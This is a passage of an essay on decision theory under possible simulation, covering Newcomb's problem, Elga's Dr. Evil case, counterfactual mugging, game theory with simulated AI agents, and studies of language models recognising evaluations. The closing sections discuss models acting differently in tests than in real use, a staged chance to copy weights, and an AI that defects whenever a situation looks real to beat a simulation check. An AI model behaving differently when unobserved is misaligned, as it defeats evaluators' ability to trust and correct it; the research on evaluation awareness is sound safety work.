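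This objection is strong at accuracies of 90% or even 99%. It is weaker at the 99.99% that Neal has in mind, because a predictor that accurate must also be right about the people who count letters. In 2006 he argued that anyone who wants to treat the problem as a paradox has the burden of at least hinting at how such accuracy is possible without simulation or influence from the future. That seems fair for human players, but someone who has a computer program's source code can sometimes prove what the program will do without running it.

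Simulation may also be impossible. Under classical physics, a predictor could in principle measure a brain to any precision. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect copies, because nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. Nobody knows whether thought depends on such fine detail. Neal guesses that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being quite similar to you, but that for some people the copy would have a significant chance of choosing differently. Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, takes seriously the possibility that minds can't be copied well enough, though he warns that the puzzles copying would create are no evidence that copying is impossible.

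None of these obstacles applies to an AI program on an ordinary computer, which a predictor could copy exactly and run in the same artificial surroundings. Neal treats this as a different problem, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would make two conscious beings or one. He asks which it would be if a single computer did every operation twice to catch errors.

One way to avoid the question is to identify with the prediction even if the predictor simulates nobody. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* suggests that if you believe something will act exactly as you do, perhaps you should treat it as a copy of you. Any predictor with accuracy R above one half can be described as one that simulates you with probability 2R − 1 and otherwise tosses a coin. A thirder who follows CDT would then take one box whenever R exceeds 0.5005, as EDT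 recommends. But if you know that the predictor used a table of birthplaces and exam grades, nothing in that table can think, so your only reason to believe that you might be the prediction would be that the belief produces the winning policy.

### Would the simulation be like you, and would it care?

Even if the predictor does run a simulation, the argument requires the simulation to be conscious, to be unable to detect its situation and to care about the original's money. You can doubt all three and still take one box. Let z be the probability that a simulation would be conscious, g the probability that it would notice nothing odd, and v the value it puts on a dollar for the original, compared with a dollar for itself. If you treat these as independent and are a thirder, CDT recommends one box when

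s × z × g × v > K/M

Suppose s, z and g are each one half and v is a tenth. Their product is 0.0125, well above the 0.001 needed for CDT to recommend taking one box. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the product would have to exceed 0.1, so CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Much of the argument's strength therefore comes from how large the million is relative to the small prize.

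If detailed simulation is possible but produces only a philosophical zombie, which behaves like you but has no experience, then z is zero. Since you have experiences, you know you are the original. Neal thinks you should then treat the predictor like one that sorts people into groups. Few people are sure enough about consciousness to put z below one in a thousand.

To keep the simulation from detecting that it is one, the predictor has to simulate the room as well as the player, and seal the real room against outside events. The simulation also has to finish before the original starts deliberating. Neal suggests using a faster computer or, less practically, a strong gravitational field to slow down time for the original. The argument fails if you can recognise any difference between the two situations. If you knew that the simulation wore red shoes and yours were blue, you would know that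 you were the original, and CDT would recommend both boxes even if shoes had no effect on anyone's choice. The predictor can't solve this by telling you which one you are, because telling only the original would put the simulation in a different situation, where it may choose differently, and telling both that they are the original would give neither any information.

The most debatable assumption is that the simulation cares about the original. The simulation will probably cease to exist soon after it chooses, and it will never spend the money. Neal considers a player who wouldn't care about the original if she were the simulation. Nothing she did as the simulation would then matter to her, so she should choose as if she were the original. In that case the theories disagree again, because EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both.

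Neal doubts that anyone could consistently be so indifferent. You change from minute to minute, so if you cared only about exactly the person you are now, you wouldn't care about your own future either. A selfish player can answer that her future self will continue her life, whereas the original will continue a life that split from the simulation's some time ago. This preference is coherent, and argument alone can't remove it. But if you are certain of the rest, v has to be only 0.001, and anyone who planned to give the million to charity has no reason to discount it at all. Aaronson stipulates that your goal is to maximise what the real you earns. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that this assumption may be where the argument fails, but adds that someone designing an agent would want to build the preference in.

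### Several simulations

If a predictor can't simulate you perfectly, it might run several simulations and go by the majority. Neal works out the case of three simulations, in which each of them and the original separately randomise, taking one box with probability p. The predictor fills the box with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the original wins Mq + K(1 − p) on average. The best p satisfies p(1 − p) = K/(6M), which gives p = 0.99983. The original then takes both boxes about once in 6,000 games, which is worth an average of 17 cents. Two or more simulations take both boxes only about once in 12 million games, which costs 8 cents. The average is $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than by always taking one box.

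A player inside the problem can reach the same answer. She has a one in four chance of being the original, in which case one-boxing costs her $1,000. Otherwise she is a simulation, and her choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.99983 the expected gain and loss from one-boxing are equal, so she is willing to choose at random.

Neal thinks the eight cents refute the idea that the original and its simulations are one person, who must make the same choice everywhere. If they had to act alike, they could never do better than $1,000,000. This argument works against anyone who defends one-boxing by claiming that all copies must take the same number of boxes. It doesn't count against UDT, or against FDT if the procedure's output can be a probability, because the calculation gives every copy the same p, and copies that share this policy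 sometimes act differently.

CDT has a problem here that UDT doesn't have. If a player is certain that all her copies will take both boxes, her own vote can't change the majority, so CDT recommends both boxes and the original leaves with $1,000. Always taking both is therefore also a ratifiable, or stable, policy. In this example, though, CDT recommends one box if she thinks each copy has even a small chance, more than about 1 in 6,000, of taking one box.

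In other cases, a wider range of expectations leads to the worse policy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* gives an example in which Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first decision, and Dorothea suffers if Theodora testifies on either occasion. Each time, Theodora behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and did what most of them did with probability 5/6. By thirding, Dorothea should be 6/7 sure that she is one of the six simulations. Her best policy is to stay silent with probability 0.88, but always testifying is also stable, and she is drawn towards it whenever she expects to stay silent with probability below 0.36.

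Jessica Taylor proved a general result of this kind in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016), where SIA is another name for thirding. In problems where all the dependence comes from copies, the policy that UDT recommends is always stable under CDT with thirding, but a stable policy need not be the best one. Some predictors can't be modelled by copies. Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises at all, and no number of sampled choices can produce such a sudden jump between certainty and near-certainty. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* shows that in some problems with such jumps, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy acceptable under CDT.

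### When the boxes are transparent

If you can see the million and know that you are the original, both EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes. But a simulation may also see a million, so if you might be one, seeing it doesn't prove that the real box is full. Suppose a perfect predictor shows its simulation a full box and fills the real one only if the simulation leaves the $1,000. If you intend to take both boxes and see the million, you can infer that you are the simulation, because the original would have found the box empty. Taking both would then cost the original nearly a million dollars, so both CDT and EDT recommend taking one box.

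The predictor might instead look for a forecast that will come true, and it could run its simulations in several ways. It could show an empty box first or a full one, and it could stop as soon as the simulation's choice fits what it saw, meaning one box next to a full box or both next to an empty one. The real box then depends on the player's policy:

| Your policy | One simulation, sees a full box | One simulation, sees an empty box | Second simulation only if the first choice doesn't fit | Always two simulations, one for each case |
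|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Always both | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| One if full, both if empty | Full | Empty | Same as the first box shown | Default |
| Both if full, one if empty | Empty | Full | Default | Default |

"Default" is what the predictor does when the simulations give it no definite answer. If the only simulation sees an empty box, anyone who sees a full one must be the original, and EDT and CDT again recommend taking both. But if there is more than about one chance in a thousand that a single simulation sees a full box, the possible million outweighs the $1,000.

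A predictor that stops at the first fitting choice also gives CDT a reason to take one box when it looks full, since that choice alone may determine whether the real box is full. If the predictor always runs two simulations, its default matters. When the default is an empty box, a player who expects to take both boxes on seeing it empty gains nothing by taking only one on seeing it full, because the real box will be empty either way. Always taking both is then stable under CDT, although always taking one would win the million.

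MacAskill's Bomb also has two stable policies if you may be the simulation, the simulated person sees a bomb, and burning in a simulation harms nobody. If you are disposed to take the left box, the original person almost never finds a bomb there, so when you see one you can be practically certain that you are the simulation. Taking the left box then saves the original person $100. If you are disposed to take the right box, both the original and the simulation see a bomb. You then have even odds of being the original, and switching to the left box would be absurd. CDT therefore endorses whichever disposition you already have. But it is hard to accept that burning in a simulation harms nobody, and without that assumption CDT recommends the right box.

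### Paying Omega as a possible simulation

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* applies the argument to counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega simulates you only if you win the toss, and tells the simulation that you lost. When Omega asks you for $100, you are equally likely to be the original who lost or the simulation of someone who won. CDT therefore assigns paying an expected value of $4,950, the same value UDT assigns to the policy of paying. Halfers and thirders agree here, because Omega asks exactly one person for money whichever way the coin lands.

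With more simulations, CDT can accept a bad bargain. Let Omega ask for $101 after a loss and give only $100 after a win, and let it run two simulations after a win and give the prize only if both pay. A thirder who is asked for money is two thirds sure that she is a simulation. If she expects the other simulation to pay, paying is worth

⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33

Yet a policy of paying loses 50 cents a game on average. Each simulation takes credit for the whole $100, which the original receives only once. Refusing is also stable, and UDT recommends it.

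Omega must also use the simulation's answer. If Omega predicts your choice without simulating you, but a friend simulates you being asked for the money, you again have even odds of being a simulation. Paying as your friend's simulation earns nothing for the original you, so under CDT you should keep your $100.

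## How should an agent treat the suspicion that it is being simulated or tested?

So far the agent has known that a predictor exists and what it does with her choice. An agent who only suspects that she is being simulated or tested knows neither. Her choice might determine whether a real box is filled or how somebody treats her, or it might have no effect. She needs a credence that she is in such a situation and some idea of what the people running it want.

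### Dr. Evil's duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force tells him in a message that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's exactly, including reading this message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

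Elga argues that Dr. Evil should surrender. His indifference principle says that if you know you are one of several people in the same possible world who can't tell their situations apart, you should give equal credence to being each of them. Dr. Evil should therefore think it as likely as not that he is Dup, his duplicate.

Let c be his credence that he is Dup, T the badness of the torture, and C what he loses by giving up his plan. Suppose he cares only about what happens to himself. Surrendering saves him T if he is Dup and costs him C if he is Dr. Evil, so EDT and CDT both recommend it when

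cT > (1 − c)C

At even odds, he should surrender if torture would be worse than losing the plan.

UDT's recommendation depends on whom he cared about before the message came, when he still knew he was Dr. Evil. If he cared only about Dr. Evil, he would lose C and gain nothing under a policy of surrendering, so UDT recommends refusing, even though Dup then suffers. If he cared about any duplicate as much as himself, UDT also recommends surrendering when T is larger than C.

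### Should he give even odds?

Dr. Evil can't rule out being Dup by remembering being Dr. Evil, because Dup has the same memories, though his are misleading. Elga compares Dr. Evil to a man locked in the trunk of his car who knows that he will wake at one o'clock and again at two, with no memory of the first waking. When the man wakes, he can't work out the time from his failure to remember an earlier waking.

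That makes Dr. Evil unsure who he is, but it doesn't yet give him a probability. To get one, Elga imagines that researchers copy a man called Al overnight and toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. They let only Al wake if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Someone wakes with Al's memories either way, so waking is no evidence about the coin, and whoever wakes should still give heads a 10% probability.

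Now let both of them wake whatever the coin does, and let x be the credence that Al then gives to being Al. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads would be

0.1x / (0.1x + 0.9(1 − x))

He would have the same evidence as in the first case, so this should equal 10%, which it does only if x is one half. But someone who is 90% sure that he is Al can run the algebra in reverse, get 50% for heads, and reject the 10%. The argument will therefore persuade only people who find the 10% convincing in its own right. The 10% is hard to reject, though, because Al can foresee that anyone who trusted his memories on waking would be confident of heads, although tails is nine times as likely.

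In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A fair coin involves risk because you know the odds, but Dr. Evil arguably faces uncertainty because he has no basis for any odds. Weatherson adds that such principles tend to become incoherent in some paradoxical cases, and he doubts the concept of evidence that Elga relies on. Even if Weatherson is right, Dr. Evil may have to surrender. If he assigns no odds and plans for the worst case, he compares T with C, just as he would at even odds.

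### Why should he believe the message?

Elga's story rules out the reply most people would give, that the Force is bluffing. A bluff would be the natural suspicion because Dr. Evil can't see the replica, so a convincing letter would work just as well if there were none. Writing a letter is also far easier than copying a man, which requires astonishing technology.

Let h be his credence, before he considers which of the two he might be, that the duplicate exists and the Force will carry out its threat. The indifference principle doesn't settle how h determines c, because it compares only people in the same possible world. He also needs halfing or thirding, as you do when a predictor may or may not simulate you. On halfing, c is h/2, and he should surrender when h is above 2C/(T + C). On thirding, c is h/(1 + h), and he should surrender when h is above C/T.

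| How bad the torture is, compared with losing the plan | Surrender if h is above (halfing) | Surrender if h is above (thirding) |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as bad | 67% | 50% |
| 10 times as bad | 18% | 10% |
| 1,000 times as bad | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Dr. Evil should therefore ignore a modest threat from an unknown sender, but perhaps not a terrible one. The sender chooses how terrible to make the threat, so Dr. Evil should find larger threats less credible, as he would extravagant promises.

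The Force could support its claim by including a transcript of his private thoughts. The transcript would suggest that the Force can copy him, but not that it has done so, since a sender with the technology could still choose not to make a copy.

### What a policy of surrender invites

If people learn that Dr. Evil surrenders to such messages, they have a reason to send more of them. Suppose that senders can tell in advance how he would respond. If he would surrender, someone always writes, and he loses C. If he would refuse, most senders don't bother, but with probability ε somebody creates a duplicate anyway and tortures him. Even if Dr. Evil minds the duplicate's suffering as much as his own, refusing is the better policy when

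εT < C

If torture is ten times as bad as losing the plan, ε has to be below 10%. UDT takes this effect into account, but EDT and CDT don't, so they recommend surrendering if he believes the message.

Dr. Evil could also protect himself by making copies of his own. Elga imagines him filling the battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as he is and each due for torture if it surrenders. They work like an opposite predictor that he has built himself. With e such brains, and p duplicates that the Force will torture for refusing, he should surrender when

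pT > eT + C

If torture is worse for Dr. Evil than losing his plan, the side with more copies wins. If he makes hundreds, the Force can make thousands, and he can then make millions. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the fate of the Earth depending on this kind of "brain race". If the Force knew that Dr. Evil had a policy of refusing to surrender, both sides would have much less reason to start one.

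### What would be evidence that you are a simulation?

Most agents who suspect they are being simulated or tested won't have received a message telling them so. Looking for flaws in their surroundings won't help much, because a simulation good enough to predict them can't contain many, and noticing nothing odd rules out only a bad simulation.

Better evidence concerns who might be simulating people. Elga retells the philosopher Hartry Field's story about a maintenance man who dusts brains in vats and notices that their program is titled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". Nothing about his experience is suspicious, but he now has good reason to think that some of the brains feel exactly as he does. If many do, he should be confident that he is one of them.

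Elga distinguishes the maintenance man's suspicion from the ordinary sceptical worry that nothing exists except one deluded brain. You may reasonably give that worry very little credence, because it contradicts most of what you believe about the world. The maintenance man, however, has described the world correctly and suspects only that he is somewhere else in it. You can therefore demand strong evidence that anybody runs simulations of people in your position, but once you have it, you can't dismiss the idea that you are one of those simulations merely because it is strange.

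Your credence that you are in a simulation depends on whether anyone could simulate you, whether they would want to, and how many simulations they would run. Few people would want to know in advance which socks you will choose, but many might want to know whether you would betray a partner. The number of simulations can matter a lot. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody is running 10,000 simulations of your present choice, and otherwise expect none. Thirding gives you a credence of about 1% that you are in one of them, while halfing gives about one in a million. With a single simulation, the two rules differ by at most a factor of two.

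If somebody can simulate your thoughts accurately, there may also be no real game, with no actual participant and no money at the end. Neal sets this possibility aside in his analysis, but remarks that it "would in reality loom large".

As long as you care only about the money, this possibility doesn't affect your choice. Let r be your credence that you are the person at the real boxes, c that you are a simulation whose choice fills a real box, and u that no real boxes exist. In the last case both choices earn nothing, so CDT recommends one box when

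cM > rK

and u doesn't appear. Even at u = 99%, the remaining 1% decides. But people rarely run simulations for no reason. If they intend to act on what they observe, your choice has consequences in those cases too, and you need to ask what they are trying to find out.

### When a partner can simulate you

One common reason to simulate somebody is to decide whether to trust them. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study this in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. They have AI agents in mind, because anyone who has an agent's source code may be able to run it in advance. Their simulator decides whether a forecast is worth the payoff it gives up to get one, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem follows a fixed rule. The other player knows that the simulator has this choice.

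In their main example, Alice is considering whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If it cooperates, she and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes everything. For $7,000, she can first hire a programmer to simulate the AI, and then trust it only if the simulation cooperates. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's result first:

| | The AI cooperates | The AI defects |
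|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium because she expects Bobble to defect. Adding that row creates an equilibrium in which they usually cooperate. Bobble has the AI defect 7% of the time, which makes Alice's expected loss from blind trust equal to the cost of simulating. Alice trusts blindly one time in six, so Bobble gains an average of $25,000 whether the AI defects ($150,000/6) or cooperates. Alice gains an average of $16,250. The equilibrium in which she walks out also remains.

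Alice simulates five times in six because of Bobble's payoffs, which don't depend on her costs, so cheaper simulation doesn't lead her to simulate more often. If the price of simulation falls to $1,000, Bobble's AI defects only 1% of the time. If the price rises above $20,000, cooperation no longer pays for Alice. An AI that always cooperates has one real run and an average of 5/6 of a simulated run, so by thirding, its credence that it is in the simulation should be 5/11, or about 45%.

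Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation can benefit both players in nearly all games where a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. In other games it can do harm:

- In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator.
- Simulation can hurt the simulator even when it is free and voluntary. If the other player knows that you will see her move and respond to it, she can commit herself to the move that suits her.
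- Both players lose if cooperation depends on privacy. Two founders could run a profitable business together, but one of them keeps her share in an account with a password. If her partner can simulate her choosing the password, he will steal the money, so she never joins the business.

These results assume that a simulation reveals the exact act, even if the agent randomises. If Alice could learn only the AI's probability of cooperating, she would trust it at anything above 80%, so Bobble would set the probability just above 80% and leave her with almost no expected profit. Paying $7,000 to learn this would be a waste, and cooperation would collapse. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) deals with agents whose random choices a simulator can't foresee. One of its proofs concerns a game in which no pair of fixed choices is stable. If one player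 trusts, the other does better by defecting, which gives the first player a reason to simulate. But the other player then does better by cooperating, and the first no longer has a reason to simulate.

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the players together watch a simulation of their own situation, in which the simulated players may watch a further simulation, and so on. Such games are equivalent to repeated games, where players can respond to how others behaved earlier. The paper's prediction that joint simulation would typically benefit everyone depends on the players having to opt in, whereas Dr. Evil had no choice.

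Trust based on simulation also has practical limits. Bobble could supply false source code, or change the code after sharing it. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the method fails if an agent can tell a simulation from reality. They expect such detection to become harder to prevent as AI agents grow more capable.

### How well do language models recognise tests?

Developers test language models before release, often in staged situations that would be dangerous if real. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models can tell tests from ordinary use. They gave the models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

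Each model's result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025), which used 1,000 transcripts and found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model in the earlier study was below a simple human baseline.

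These figures measure what models can do when asked, which may differ from what they notice unprompted. Models might also answer dishonestly, and their scores partly reflect which model wrote a transcript rather than whether the conversation was real. Every model that Li and colleagues checked rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations.

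Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models, in which detecting a test and behaving differently in it did not always occur together. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

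Newer models may be more sensitive to signs of testing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which models were tempted to take a shortcut. Starting the prompt with a sentence that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The added sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

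Anthropic has looked inside its models for the same effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes its finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or by how much. Another language model, Beam, voiced suspicion about as rarely in most safety tests as in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) doesn't treat Beam's silence as evidence that it was unaware, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

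Testers have responded by making tests more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), human raters scored Claude Sonnet 4.6's awareness of being tested at 0.62 out of 1 in ordinary tests and 0.26 in more realistic ones, but the second figure comes from only three transcripts. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests that start from real conversations with identifying details removed, so a model has much less to recognise as a test.

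### How much weight should a suspicion get?

To turn recognition into a credence, an agent also needs to know how common tests are. In a worked example, suppose the scores for tests and for real use follow two bell curves of equal width, and the agent sets its cut-off so that it is equally accurate about both. An AUROC of 0.89 then means that it classifies 81% of cases correctly, so a situation that looks like a test is about 4.2 times as likely to occur in a test as in real use. The credence that it is in a test should be:

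| AUROC | 1% are tests, looks like a test | 1% are tests, looks real | Half are tests, looks like a test | Half are tests, looks real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 69% | 31% |
| 0.89 | 4.1% | 0.2% | 81% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 6.8% | 0.1% | 88% | 12% |

If only 1% of the situations an agent faces are tests, even the best of these agents should think a situation that looks like a test is probably real.

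The agent should, however, consider the share of tests among situations of the same kind. Developers may stage a rare and dangerous opportunity, such as a chance for the model to copy its own weights, a thousand times for every time it really arises. An agent that distinguishes tests from real situations with an AUROC of 0.89 should then be 99.6% sure that it is in a test, even if the opportunity looks real. As in the Dr. Evil case, its credence depends mainly on who would arrange such a situation and how often.

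An AI can undermine Alice's arrangement with Bobble even if it can't always tell whether it is being simulated. Suppose Alice simulates the AI once before every deal, and it defects whenever its situation looks real. If it can tell simulation from reality with 81% accuracy, it passes her check 81% of the time and then usually defects. On average, Bobble makes about $102,000 a deal, compared with $25,000 from honest cooperation, and Alice loses about $68,000.

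An agent that would do the same thing in a test and in reality doesn't need to estimate how likely it is that it's being tested. Anthropic asks for that consistency in its constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, and calls it prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real. Expected utility often supports this advice even when a test is almost certain. If the probability of a test is 99.6%, the odds are about 240 to 1, so an agent should still take care if carelessness in the real case would do more than 240 times as much harm as unnecessary care in a test.
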